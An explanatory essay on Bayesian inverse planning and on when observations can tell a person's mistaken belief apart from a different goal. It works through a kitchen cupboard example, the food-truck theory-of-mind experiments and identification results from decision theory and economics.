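# Telling a Mistaken Belief from a Different Goal: Which Observations Separate the Two

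## Why one action can reveal a mistake or a different goal

A person's action depends on both their beliefs and their goals, so anyone explaining it has to infer two things from one piece of evidence. Psychologists, economists, and engineers who build robots and software assistants all face this problem. Much of their formal work on it uses Bayesian inverse planning, in which an observer infers what beliefs and goals would have led a roughly rational planner to act as the person did. The method is good at comparing explanations, but sometimes a mistaken belief and a different goal predict the action equally well, so observing it doesn't help tell them apart. A small example shows why.

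A kitchen has two cupboards, with coffee in the left one and tea in the right one. A person opens the left cupboard. They may want coffee and know where it is, or they may want tea and mistakenly believe it is in the left cupboard. Someone watching sees the same action in either case.

The difference matters when the observer, such as a friend or a household robot, wants to help. Someone who wants coffee needs little or no help, but someone who wants tea needs to hear that it is in the right cupboard. Tomorrow, the coffee drinker will open the left cupboard again, while the tea drinker, having found coffee there today, will presumably open the right one. An observer who concludes from one opened door that the person likes coffee will predict the wrong cupboard and probably buy the wrong drink if the person wants tea.

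Roboticists have built this distinction into their tests. In one scene in *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020), a person reaches for a box. If the person holds a false belief about the boxes, a helper should hand over the other one. If the person has watched everything that happened to the boxes, they have no false belief and are reaching for the box to throw it away. In *MindHelper* (2026), a test for assistive robots, correcting a false belief and completing an unstated goal are separate tasks, and the robot should not mention a false belief until it hinders the person.

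In software, the stakes are more ordinary and probably larger. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who sees an error message about a missing Python module and asks an AI agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. An agent that does as the user asks will reinstall the package without fixing the error. In an exploratory analysis of SWE-Chat, a collection of real coding sessions, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of user instructions incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents noticed and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases.

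Their benchmark is limited as a test of telling mistakes from goals, because all 390 of its scenarios contain a mistaken belief by construction. An agent that took every odd request for a mistake would always be right about that in the benchmark, but real users sometimes do want a clean reinstall.

### Working backwards from an action

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) defines planning as producing a plan for a goal, and inverse planning as inferring a goal from a plan. When the agent's beliefs also matter, the observer has to infer a belief and a goal together.

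The observer starts with a prior, which is the probability they assign to each pair of belief and goal before the person acts. For each pair, the observer then estimates the likelihood, which is the probability of the action if that pair were the true one, by imagining a person with that belief and goal and working out how that person would plan and act. The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every pair and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each pair given the action.

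Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested how closely people's judgements follow a calculation of this sort. Their participants watched an animated student leave his office to find lunch. He could see a Korean food truck but walked past it and around a building, found a Lebanese truck on the far side, then turned back and ate at the Korean one. A Mexican truck had not come to campus that day. The 16 participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

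A model that inferred beliefs and goals together gave the same reading. Over 73 such scenes, its estimates of the student's beliefs correlated with people's at 0.78. For a version in which the student knew where every truck was, that correlation was −0.02, and the correlation for what he wanted was also lower (0.72 against 0.91). The student was a marker on a screen with no real beliefs or goals, so the experiment can't show whether people's readings were correct. It does show that a model of how people explain actions has to allow for false beliefs, even if we only care about the goal.

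### Two kinds of mistaken belief

The student was wrong about the state of the world, in this case which truck stood where, and so is the tea drinker at the left cupboard. A person can also be right about where everything is but wrong about what their actions do. For example, someone at the hob may see that the pan is on the right-hand burner but turn the knob for the left-hand one because they have the knobs mixed up. Their internal dynamics, meaning their model of what their actions do, differ from the real dynamics.

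Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a method around this second kind of mistake. They assume that a person acts almost optimally given a faulty model of the controls, and they estimate that model from the person's actions. Earlier models usually attributed poor choices to random noise or a known bias. In a test with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, the estimated model explained the players' actions better than the game's real dynamics did.

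Ignoring the faulty model makes predictions worse and can also lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. This happened in their simulations when the observer assumed that the person had the dynamics right. As in the cupboard problem, if a player steers left in the belief that this will take the craft right, such an observer would conclude that the player wants to go left.

They avoid this problem by learning the person's internal dynamics from tasks in which the observer already knows the goal. The method could in principle work without knowing the goal, but they found that this usually made the correct dynamics too difficult to learn.

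### The numbers in the kitchen

Suppose that the observer has no idea whether the person wants coffee or tea, and so gives each goal a prior of 0.5. Most people who use this kitchen know where things are, so the observer gives the correct belief about the cupboards a prior of 0.8 and the reversed belief 0.2. Belief and goal are independent at the outset: wanting tea makes nobody more likely to have the cupboards wrong. Finally, the person opens the cupboard that suits their belief and goal with probability 0.9, and the other one with probability 0.1, which leaves some room for slips. (A full planning model would compute these last two figures from costs and rewards.)

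The person opens the left cupboard, and the observer works through the four pairs.

| Goal | Belief about the cupboards | Prior | Probability of "left" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Correct | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Tea | Reversed | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Tea | Correct | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Coffee | Reversed | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

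The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each of them by that total gives the last column.

The action has raised the observer's probability that the person wants coffee from 0.5 to 0.74. The probability that the person wants tea and knows where it is started equal to that of the leading explanation, but has dropped from 0.40 to 0.08. This explanation now holds only if the action was a slip.

The observer has learned nothing about the belief by itself. The probability that the person has the cupboards right was 0.80 and is still 0.80 (0.72 plus 0.08). Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) found a milder form of this imbalance between goals and beliefs in an earlier food-truck study, *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Their model's inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.90 for what the student wanted and 0.76 for what he believed. Their explanation is that actions often show a goal directly.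 A thirsty woman reaches for the glass, for example, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it.

The kitchen example exaggerates the effect because the observer started out considering the two goals equally likely. If the observer had known that the person wanted tea, seeing the left door opened would have raised the probability of a reversed belief from 0.20 to 0.69. If the observer had known that the person wanted coffee, it would have lowered that probability to about 0.03. Belief and goal were therefore independent before the action but dependent after it, so whatever the observer later learns about one should change what they think about the other. In their 2017 study, Baker and colleagues call this coupling "joint inference."

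### The ratio that stays put

The observer cares most about two explanations, coffee with a correct belief and tea with a reversed one. Their probabilities were 0.40 and 0.10 before the person moved, and are 0.72 and 0.18 afterwards. Both rose because the slips became less probable, but the ratio between them is still 4 to 1.

The reason follows from Bayes' rule, which a LessWrong explainer by DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby gives as posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. In a worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022), a positive test result has probability 0.99 under one hypothesis and 0.02 under its rival. The ratio is about 50, which raises the odds of the first hypothesis from roughly 1:200 to 1:4. In the kitchen example, the ratio is 0.9 /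 0.9 = 1, so the observation doesn't change the odds.

More of the same evidence would not help separate the two leading explanations. If the person reached for the left door again before looking inside, the probability of a slip would fall almost to zero, but the two leading explanations would have probabilities of about 0.79 and 0.20, which is still a ratio of 4 to 1.

Belief-goal confounding occurs when different pairs of belief and goal predict the same observations, so the observations can't show which pair is correct. In the 2011 paper, Baker and colleagues call the inference "fundamentally ill-posed" and illustrate it with a student named Harold, who walks across campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. The natural explanation is that he wants a book and wrongly believes the library opens on Sundays. But he may have been almost sure it would be closed and needed the book badly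 enough to walk there on the slim chance that it was open. A stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief and produce the same walk. And if Harold is already carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box.

Economists have the same problem with larger decisions. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, observed that people's choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers commonly deal with this by assuming what the expectations are. He would prefer that they measure them. Researchers still make such assumptions, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a strong assumption that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. In the kitchen example, the equivalent is to assume that everyone knows where the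 tea is. This removes the reversed beliefs from the table, which alone raises the observer's confidence that the person wants coffee from 74% to 90%.

If the action does not decide between the two explanations, the prior does. The 4 to 1 odds in the kitchen example come from the observer's prior assumption that people usually know where things are in the cupboards, and the action did not change them. If a housemate who knows the person as a tea drinker sees the same scene and puts the prior for tea at 0.9, tea with a reversed belief leads coffee with a correct one by 9 to 4. The two observers favour opposite explanations, even though both saw the same door open and calculated correctly.

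It is reasonable to rely on a prior that is well founded, and the housemate's may be based on years of breakfasts. But an observer who wants to settle the question from the person's behaviour needs an observation that is more probable under one explanation than the other. The first observer starts at 4 to 1 in favour of the person wanting coffee and having the cupboards right. An observation four times as probable if the person wants tea and has the cupboards mixed up would only make the two explanations equally probable.

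## Setting up a joint model of beliefs and goals

In the kitchen example, the observer assumed a 0.9 probability that a person opens the cupboard that suits their belief and goal. That is a reasonable guess with two doors, but it is much harder to guess how likely a hungry student is to walk past one food truck to look for another. To work out such probabilities, the observer needs a model of how a belief and a goal together produce an action.

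The usual choice is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes someone making a series of choices without seeing everything that matters to them. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards and costs, and what the person can see in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Baker and colleagues used a POMDP in their 2017 study of the student and the food trucks, which is simple enough to show how these parts fit together.

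### From possible worlds to an action

The observer starts by listing the ways the world might be. The kitchen has two possibilities, with the tea either on the right or on the left. The student can see the Korean truck from his office door, so he is unsure only about the far parking spot, which may hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck, or nothing.

A belief assigns a probability to each of these worlds. The student might think it 70% likely that the Mexican truck is there, 20% likely that the Lebanese one is, and 10% likely that the spot is empty. This allows for more than the two beliefs in the kitchen table example, where the person was certain and either right or wrong.

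The model represents the student's goals as utilities, one for each truck. In the 2011 version, Baker and colleagues let each truck's utility range from −20 to 100 in increments of 20, and subtracted 1 for every action. A utility of 40 therefore offsets about 40 steps of walking. Nothing is added or subtracted after the student has eaten, so he does best by finding a good lunch without walking too far.

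The observer also needs a rule for how the student updates his beliefs from what he sees. After each step, the student's new probability for a world is proportional to his old probability for it multiplied by the probability of seeing what he saw if that world were real. When he rounds the building and sees the Lebanese truck, his probabilities for the other two worlds fall almost to zero, but not quite in the 2011 version, which allows a small chance that he overlooks something in plain view.

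The last part is the softmax choice rule, which turns the value of each action into a probability:

Pr(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The value of an action is the reward the person can expect after taking it, minus the costs still to come. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. When β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action.

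This rule can produce the 0.9 in the kitchen example. Suppose that opening a cupboard takes one unit of effort, and that a person who opens the wrong one then has to open the other. Someone who wants tea and is sure it is on the left expects to need 1 unit if they start on the left and 2 if they start on the right. With β at about 2.2, they start on the left with probability 0.9. If they are only 70% sure, the expected effort is 1.3 units starting on the left and 1.7 starting on the right, and the probability falls to 0.71. A person who is certain but careless, with β at about 0.9, would also start on the left 71% of the time, so a weak belief and an unreliable choice can produce the same behavior.

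People seem to allow for slips when they watch others. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) built a treasure-hunt game around the same choice rule. Participants could pay to watch another player before moving themselves, and they often watched for a step or two longer than the model predicted. The researchers suggest that participants may have wanted to be sure the other player's last move wasn't a mistake.

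### The joint posterior

With these parts in place, the observer can run the model backwards. For a single action, Baker and colleagues write the calculation as

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

A is the action, D is what the person wants (their "desires"), P is what the person sees (the percept), and S is the situation, including where everything is. B includes the person's beliefs before looking (B₀) and after looking (B₁). The left-hand side is the joint posterior, the probability of each combination of beliefs, goal, percept and situation given the action.

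The last factor on the right, Pr(B₀, D, S), is the observer's prior. Pr(P | S) is the probability that a person in that situation sees a particular thing, which for the student depends on his line of sight. Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) applies the updating rule to give the belief he should hold after seeing it. Pr(A | B₁, D) is the softmax probability that someone with that belief and those desires acts as he did.

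In the kitchen example, the cupboard doors are shut, so the person sees nothing that bears on what is inside. Looking doesn't change their belief, so both middle factors equal 1. This leaves the prior times the choice probability, which is 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 for a person who wants coffee and knows where it is, as in the first row of the table for this example.

For a whole walk, the observer repeats the calculation at every step, and the belief after one step becomes the starting belief for the next. The observer also learns about earlier beliefs from later steps. For example, when the student turns back towards the Korean truck, the observer learns something about what the student expected to find when he set out.

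An observer can infer beliefs and goals jointly without considering every pair at once. Baker and colleagues suggest that people might alternate between the two, settling on a likely goal given their current guess about the belief, then revising that guess. Their own program went through every pair, an approach they say could become unworkable in more complex settings.

### Making beliefs countable

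We can go through all the pairs only if there are finitely many, but a belief can be any set of probabilities that add up to one. Even in the kitchen, a person could be 70% sure that the tea is on the left, or 71%, or 70.5%. Baker and colleagues therefore laid one grid over the possible beliefs and another over the possible utilities, and considered only the grid points.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used a method that is easier to picture. Their participants watched a player search boxes for the keys needed to reach one of four gems. To list the player's possible beliefs, the researchers took three "particles", each worth a third of the total probability, and spread them over the possible states in every way they could. With k particles and n states, the number of beliefs is

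(n + k − 1)! / (k! × (n − 1)!)

The kitchen has two states, so this gives four beliefs, in which the probability that the tea is on the left is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three states give ten beliefs, and nine give 165.

The observer then has to combine every belief with every goal and every state the world might really be in. With four possible goals (one for each gem), three states and ten beliefs, there are 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 combinations. Ying and colleagues' largest puzzle had 5,940. Their program could check all of them exactly, but its running time rose from about 0.1 seconds per action to about 20 seconds. They acknowledge that the method doesn't scale readily to large belief spaces.

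Another way to save work is to store a separate set of probabilities for each object's location, as *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) does. Five objects that could each be in ten places have 100,000 possible arrangements, but this method needs only 50 probabilities. However, separate probabilities can't represent links between objects. For example, someone who has mixed up two kitchen cupboards believes that if the tea is on the left, the coffee is on the right, and this method can't represent that connection.

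A coarse list of beliefs can also remove a rival explanation without the observer noticing. Harold, for example, may have walked to the locked library on a slim chance that it was open. With three particles, the smallest nonzero chance he can give it is one in three. The list can't include a desperate man acting on a 5% chance, so the observer will attribute his walk to something else, probably a more hopeful belief and a milder need. Three particles were enough for Ying and colleagues, who mainly wanted to represent which box the player thought more likely, but an observer trying to tell a knowing gamble from a mistaken belief would need more.

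### What the food-truck experiment tested

In Experiment 1 of the 2017 study, Baker and colleagues made 78 short animations by varying which trucks had come to campus, the layout of the buildings, where the student started and which path he took. They excluded five because no belief or goal in the model could make the student's path sensible, which left 73. According to the 2011 paper, the student in those five took the long way round a building when a shorter way was open.

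The researchers recruited 17 people and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. After each scene, the other 16 rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought, before setting out, was in the far spot. The student's name and colour changed from scene to scene so that participants wouldn't carry over what they had learned about an earlier student.

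The researchers compared people's ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. The first assumed that the student knew where every truck was. The second had no penalty for walking. The third, a motion heuristic, did not represent beliefs or goals and predicted the ratings from cues such as whether the student moved towards a truck. The table gives each model's correlation with people's ratings.

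| Model | What the student wanted | What he believed |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| True beliefs only | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| No cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The true-belief model still infers what the student wanted fairly well, since people often walk towards what they want. It fails on beliefs because it assumes he always knows where the trucks really are. The model that treats walking as effortless also fails on beliefs. In that model, the student loses nothing by looking behind the building, so his looking there is very weak evidence of what he expected to find.

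The motion heuristic is a bigger problem for the theory, because it predicted people's judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions fell into two clusters, while people's ratings varied much more finely, and that they had to fit ten separate weights to the ratings. The heuristic was also the worst of all the models at predicting judgements about what the student wanted. These are fair points, but the correlations for belief alone give no reason to prefer inverse planning to a few cues about movement. Their second experiment, on inferring what someone must have seen, separated the two more clearly, with correlations of 0.91 for the full model and 0.61 for the heuristic.

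The 0.91 is also less impressive than it seems, because the 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and comes back". Within a type, people's ratings of what the student wanted hardly changed, and the small differences that the model predicted didn't match theirs. The model was therefore right about seven kinds of path rather than 73 separate scenes. People's judgements about beliefs varied more within each type, and the model captured some of that variation.

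The 2011 paper and the later one probably analyse the same data, since both describe the same design, the same 78 scenes and 17 recruits with the same mix of men and women, so the earlier paper does not add independent confirmation. In the 2011 paper, Baker and colleagues also tested a model in which the student's belief never changed, whatever he saw. Its correlations fell to 0.61 for what he wanted and 0.39 for what he believed. Without the updating rule, the model could explain a change of direction only by giving the student very implausible initial beliefs.

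### Why the detour says more

The cost of walking is what makes some paths more revealing than others. Suppose that looking behind the building adds ten steps to the student's walk, wherever he ends up eating, and leave the Lebanese truck aside for a moment. The detour is worth taking only if

(probability that the Mexican truck is there) × (utility of Mexican − utility of Korean) > 10

He has to prefer the Mexican truck's food by more than 20 if he thinks there is an even chance of finding the truck, and by more than 100 if he thinks the chance is one in ten. Someone who walks past the Korean truck therefore probably wants something else quite strongly and thinks there is a fair chance of finding it. When he sees the Lebanese truck and turns back, the observer can rule out Lebanese food as the reason he walked past.

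A student's choice to go straight to the Korean truck shows only that the left-hand side was below 10. He may like Korean food best, or he may love Mexican food and be sure that the Mexican truck isn't there today. People's judgments and the model's inferences were both weaker for these scenes. According to Baker and colleagues, an observer could clearly rank the student's liking for all three trucks and his belief in all three possible worlds only when he checked the far spot and a truck was there. If he found the spot empty and came back, he had evidently hoped for another truck, but an observer couldn't tell whether it was the Lebanese or the Mexican one.

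Even the informative path fixes only a product, so desire and confidence can still trade off, as they did for Harold.

### Agreement with observers and accuracy about people

These correlations measure agreement with people watching a marker on a screen, so they don't show whether people explain real actions correctly. Baker and colleagues think that people may plan well when walking to get food, in which case the usual explanations would often be true. But observers may also expect good planning where people don't plan well, and a model that matched the observers would then make the same mistake.

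Two details of the experiment make the gap wider. The researchers chose β to fit the participants' ratings, so it measures how reliably observers expect a student to act, which may differ from how reliably students do act. They also excluded from the analysis the five paths that made no sense. An observer in a real kitchen has to explain odd actions too, and those are often the actions that make the observer suspect a mistake.

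### The assumptions that change the answer

#### The belief prior

An observer with no idea what the person believes might give every belief the same probability. In the kitchen example, the correct and the reversed belief would each have a prior of 0.5. Seeing the person open the left door would then leave the probability of coffee at exactly 0.5, so the observer would learn nothing about the goal. Opening the door was informative in the original example only because the observer thought that most people know where things are. Baker and colleagues could use a roughly flat prior and still learn a lot about what the student wanted, because he could see the Korean truck and the observer knew that he could.

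It also isn't obvious what should be given "the same probability". Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, tried two priors in a simpler game, in which the player knew where the keys were and the observer didn't. When every arrangement of the keys was equally probable, the model's correlation with people's ratings of statements about the player's beliefs was 0.86. When each statement was as likely to be true as false, it was 0.92. Only the first prior makes "there is a red key in box 1 or box 2" more probable than "there is a red key in box 1", because it is true in more arrangements. The participants seem to have ignored that difference.

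The second prior's better fit doesn't make it the right one for an observer who wants to be correct about the player. If a claim is true in more of the possible cases, that is a good reason to think it more probable. People may simply have been reporting how much evidence they had seen.

In the later study, where players could be wrong, the choice of prior mattered mainly for inferring what the player had believed at the start. The correlation for initial beliefs was 0.71 with one prior and 0.80 with the other, while for current beliefs it was almost the same with both. Once a player has looked into an empty box, the observer's earlier assumptions make little difference. The reliability parameter β also mattered more for initial beliefs. When Ying and colleagues varied it from 0.5 to 4, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 for initial beliefs, but only from 0.75 to 0.81 for current ones.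 The sensitivity of initial-belief estimates is a problem for diagnosing mistakes, because the belief that explains an action is the one the person held before finding out.

#### The set of goals

The observer can only infer goals that are on the list. Suppose the kitchen's mugs are also in the left cupboard, everyone knows this, and one visitor in five wants a mug, with the rest split evenly between coffee and tea. After the visitor opens the left door, the probability that they want coffee is 0.51, down from 0.74 in the original example, and the probability that they want a mug is 0.31. An observer who left mugs off the list would divide that 0.31 between coffee and tea, with no sign that a goal was missing.

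A model can leave out a whole kind of motive. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who share several dishes. A standard model doesn't represent their relationship, so it explains the sharing by their tastes: each of them wants to try several things. The food-truck model similarly assumes that the student looks behind the building only because doing so might lead to a better lunch. If he were just curious about which truck had come, the model would still treat his detour as evidence of what he wanted to eat.

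#### Whether belief and goal are independent beforehand

The kitchen example treated belief and goal as independent at the outset. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman (2017), in *So Good It Has to Be True*, note that standard models make the same assumption, and they tested whether people share it. Forty participants judged what a player named Josh believed just before a marble dropped through rows of pegs into one of two bins. A bet Josh chose himself would have reflected his belief, so a spinning wheel decided whether he would win or lose a dollar if the marble landed in a particular bin.

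Participants expected Josh to consider a winning result more likely, and a losing one less likely, than the same result with no money at stake. Another forty people played the game themselves, and the money had no detectable effect on their estimates. In this game, people expected wishful thinking that the players didn't show. A model adjusted to agree with the observers would have been less accurate about the players. People also use this expectation when they lie. Berke, Sterling and colleagues (2025), in *People use theory of mind to craft lies exploiting audience desires*, found that a model of liars who count on their audience's wishful thinking captured how their participants lied.

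Wishful thinking would matter in the kitchen if, say, the left cupboard were nearer and people who wanted tea tended to hope it was there. If wanting tea raised the probability of the reversed belief from 0.2 to 0.4, the odds in favour of coffee with a correct belief would fall from 4:1 to 2:1.

A more ordinary link runs the other way, because people usually know where to find the things they use. The housemate who put the prior for tea at 0.9 favoured tea with a reversed belief over coffee with a correct one by 9 to 4, but assumed that a regular tea drinker had the same 0.2 chance as anyone else of having the cupboards mixed up. Someone who makes tea in this kitchen every morning is much less likely to mix them up. If the housemate lowers the figure to 0.05 for a person who wants tea and leaves it at 0.2 for a person who wants coffee, coffee with a correct belief leads by 16 to 9. The most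 probable explanation, at 43%, is now that the person wanted tea, knew where it was, and opened the wrong door by a slip.

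## Checking whether the available observations can separate the two

An observer whose answer depends on a debatable prior will want more evidence. But some kinds of evidence can't separate a mistaken belief from a different goal, however much the observer collects. The observer can often find this out beforehand by working out what each explanation predicts.

Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they give every available observation the same probability. For example, a person who goes to the coffee cupboard may want coffee and know where it is, or may want tea and have the locations of the two reversed. These explanations are equivalent for an observer who sees only which cupboard the person tries first. They may no longer be equivalent if the observer also sees what the person does on finding coffee. A belief or goal is identified if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data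 of a given kind would determine it.

In other cases, the observations rule out only some of the explanations. Gualdani and Sinha (2019), in *Identification and inference in discrete choice models with imperfect information*, study people who may not know everything about their options. An observer who assumes very little about how much they know can narrow their preferences to a set of possibilities. Similarly, repeated choices of the left cupboard could narrow the four explanations in the kitchen to two.

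### Trading probability against utility

We calculate an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Probability and utility therefore affect the choice only through their product, so a change in one can offset a change in the other, as it did for Harold.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.3 chance of rain and would lose 10 units of utility by getting wet. Ben thinks the chance is 0.6 but would lose only 5 units. An umbrella saves each of them an expected 3 units, so if a pound is worth one unit, each should be willing to pay up to £3. Someone who knows only how much each would pay can't tell which of them thinks rain is more likely and which minds getting wet more.

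A bet seems a good way to find out. A ticket that pays £1 if it rains is worth 30p to Ana and 60p to Ben, however they feel about getting wet. The idea of measuring people's beliefs by the bets they accept goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage. In Savage's 1954 theory, an observer looks at a person's choices among "acts", each specifying what the person gets in every possible state of the world. The ticket is an act that gives £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If the person's choices meet the theory's consistency conditions, and each outcome has the same utility in every state, only one set of probabilities fits those choices.

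The last condition is strong. Suppose Ben will go to the seaside if it stays dry, so a pound is worth 1.75 units to him on a dry day and only 0.5 on a wet one. The ticket is now worth an expected 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 units to him. Each pound he pays for it is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.75 = 1 unit to him on average, so he will pay up to 30p, the same as Ana. He will still pay up to £3 for the umbrella.

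These numbers for Ben come from a formula in Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, which we can apply to each state in turn:

new utility = old utility × (old probability / new probability)

For rain the ratio is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and for dry weather it is 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75. The product of probability and utility stays the same in each state, so every act keeps the same expected utility. This works for any two beliefs that give every state some probability. An observer who knew how a person would choose between every possible pair of bets still couldn't tell which belief the person held. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* argues that the uniqueness of Savage's probabilities is therefore not a property of people's choices.

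State-dependent utilities, which vary with the state of the world, are common in the situations where beliefs matter most. In an earlier draft, Tsakas (2023) discusses a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she would probably enjoy the money more if he were well. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers, her indifference implies a 75% chance of recovery, and if it is worth nine times as much, a 50% chance.

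This example comes from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. Savage agreed that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Many later models also assume that an outcome's utility doesn't depend on the state of the world. In the food-truck model, for example, a Korean lunch has the same utility for the student whether or not the Mexican truck has come to campus.

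Tsakas (2022) reports in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that some theorists have held that it doesn't matter which pair of belief and utility is correct, because both pairs predict the same choices among acts. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict bets. But an investor who asks what a property expert believes about house prices wants to use that belief in their own decision, and the same is true of a helper in the kitchen.

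### What new information adds

Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, shows how an observer can recover beliefs without assuming that utility is the same in every state. The observer records how often people make each choice under two conditions, one of which gives them strictly better information. If the observer already knows how the information relates to the true state, one condition is enough.

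The umbrella example shows why information can help. Suppose someone pays £3 for umbrellas and 30p for tickets, and the observer doesn't know whether this person is like Ana or like Ben with his seaside plans. It rains on 30% of days, and every morning the person hears a forecast that is right 80% of the time, so the forecast is for rain on 38% of mornings.

If the person is like Ana, their probability of rain rises to 0.63 when the forecast is for rain and falls to 0.10 when it is for dry weather. Over all mornings this averages 0.30, which is their starting belief. Someone who updates correctly can't expect the forecast to shift their belief in a particular direction, so the two must match. If the person is like Ben, the same choices require probabilities of 0.86 and 0.27, which average 0.49 instead of his starting belief of 0.6. The observer therefore concludes that the person is like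 Ana.

The calculation can miss a mistaken belief because it assumes that forecasts of rain come as often as the person expects. If the person is like Ben and wrongly thinks that it rains on 60% of days, they will still hear a forecast of rain on only 38% of mornings, and after each forecast they will choose exactly as Ana would. The observer will then wrongly conclude that the person gives rain a probability of 0.3.

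Lu's method also needs many choices. Tsakas points out that nobody can collect them for a one-off event such as the husband's recovery, and proposes using bets on something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband has joined a clinical trial that gives him a 50% chance of getting a new drug rather than a placebo. His wife knows the odds but not which he got. She cares a great deal whether he recovers, but once that is settled, she has no reason to care which treatment he had. A bet on the treatment that counts only if he recovers will therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and a bet that counts only if he doesn't will reveal how likely she thinks it is if he doesn't.

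Suppose the bets show that she would think it 1/4 likely that he had the placebo if he recovered, and 2/3 likely if he didn't. Weighted by her probabilities that he does and doesn't recover, these must average to the 1/2 she was told, so she must give recovery a probability of 0.4 overall. By Bayes' rule, her probability that he recovers on the placebo is 0.4 × 1/4 ÷ 1/2 = 0.2. She would give his recovery the same probability if there were no trial.

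The method works even if she is wrong about his chances, and it also applies to facts that are already settled, such as where the tea is. It assumes that she doesn't care about the treatment itself once she knows how her husband is, which would be false if the drug had nasty side effects. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics, which lets a researcher replace an awkward assumption with one that is easier to defend.

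Other solutions rely on people who can influence the outcome. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) disputes that this is the only way to solve the problem.

### Counting the unknowns

People usually make a series of choices, and each one affects what they can do next. Observing such a series, however long, doesn't determine both belief and goal. Rawat and Rust show why by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of things that behaviour can reveal.

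Take a problem with 10 states and 4 actions. In each state, an observer with unlimited data learns how often the person takes each action. The four frequencies add up to one, so three of them are free to vary, which makes 30 free numbers over the 10 states. The unknowns are how much the person discounts later rewards (1 number), the rewards themselves (30), and the person's beliefs about which state each action will lead to (10 × 4 × 10 = 400). In general, with |S| states and |A| actions, there are

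1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns

against |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, which here means 431 against 30. The count for beliefs is a little high, because each set of ten probabilities must add up to one, but correcting for this still leaves 391 unknowns. More data of the same kind would make the 30 numbers more precise without adding any new ones.

Under the softmax choice rule, an observer can infer from these numbers only how much more the person values one action than another. If the person in the kitchen opens the left cupboard nine times out of ten, the observer can infer that they value opening it more than opening the right one by log 9, or about 2.2, on the scale set by the rule. The observer can't infer why they value it more.

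Researchers compensate for the shortage with assumptions. The table shows the effects of the usual assumptions in this example when the observer also treats the discount rate as known.

| Assumption | Unknowns left, against 30 free numbers | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The person's beliefs are correct | 30 | Mistakes about what actions lead to |
| The observer knows the rewards | 400 | A different goal |
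| Rewards and beliefs follow simple formulas | As many as the formulas have parameters | Anything the formulas can't express |

An observer who assumes the agent's beliefs are correct can measure how the world behaves and use those measurements in place of the 400 unknown beliefs. But the observer will then attribute any mistake the agent makes to an unusual goal.

Knowing the rewards isn't enough, because 400 unknowns remain. It becomes useful when combined with a simple formula for the beliefs. Economists have used this combination to estimate what professional tennis players believe about their serves. Experimenters can also set the reward themselves. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses experiments in which people saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and could earn a bonus by naming the right cage, so there was little doubt about what they wanted.

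The food-truck model relies on simple formulas that use three utilities and a fixed penalty for walking instead of a separate reward for every step in every place.

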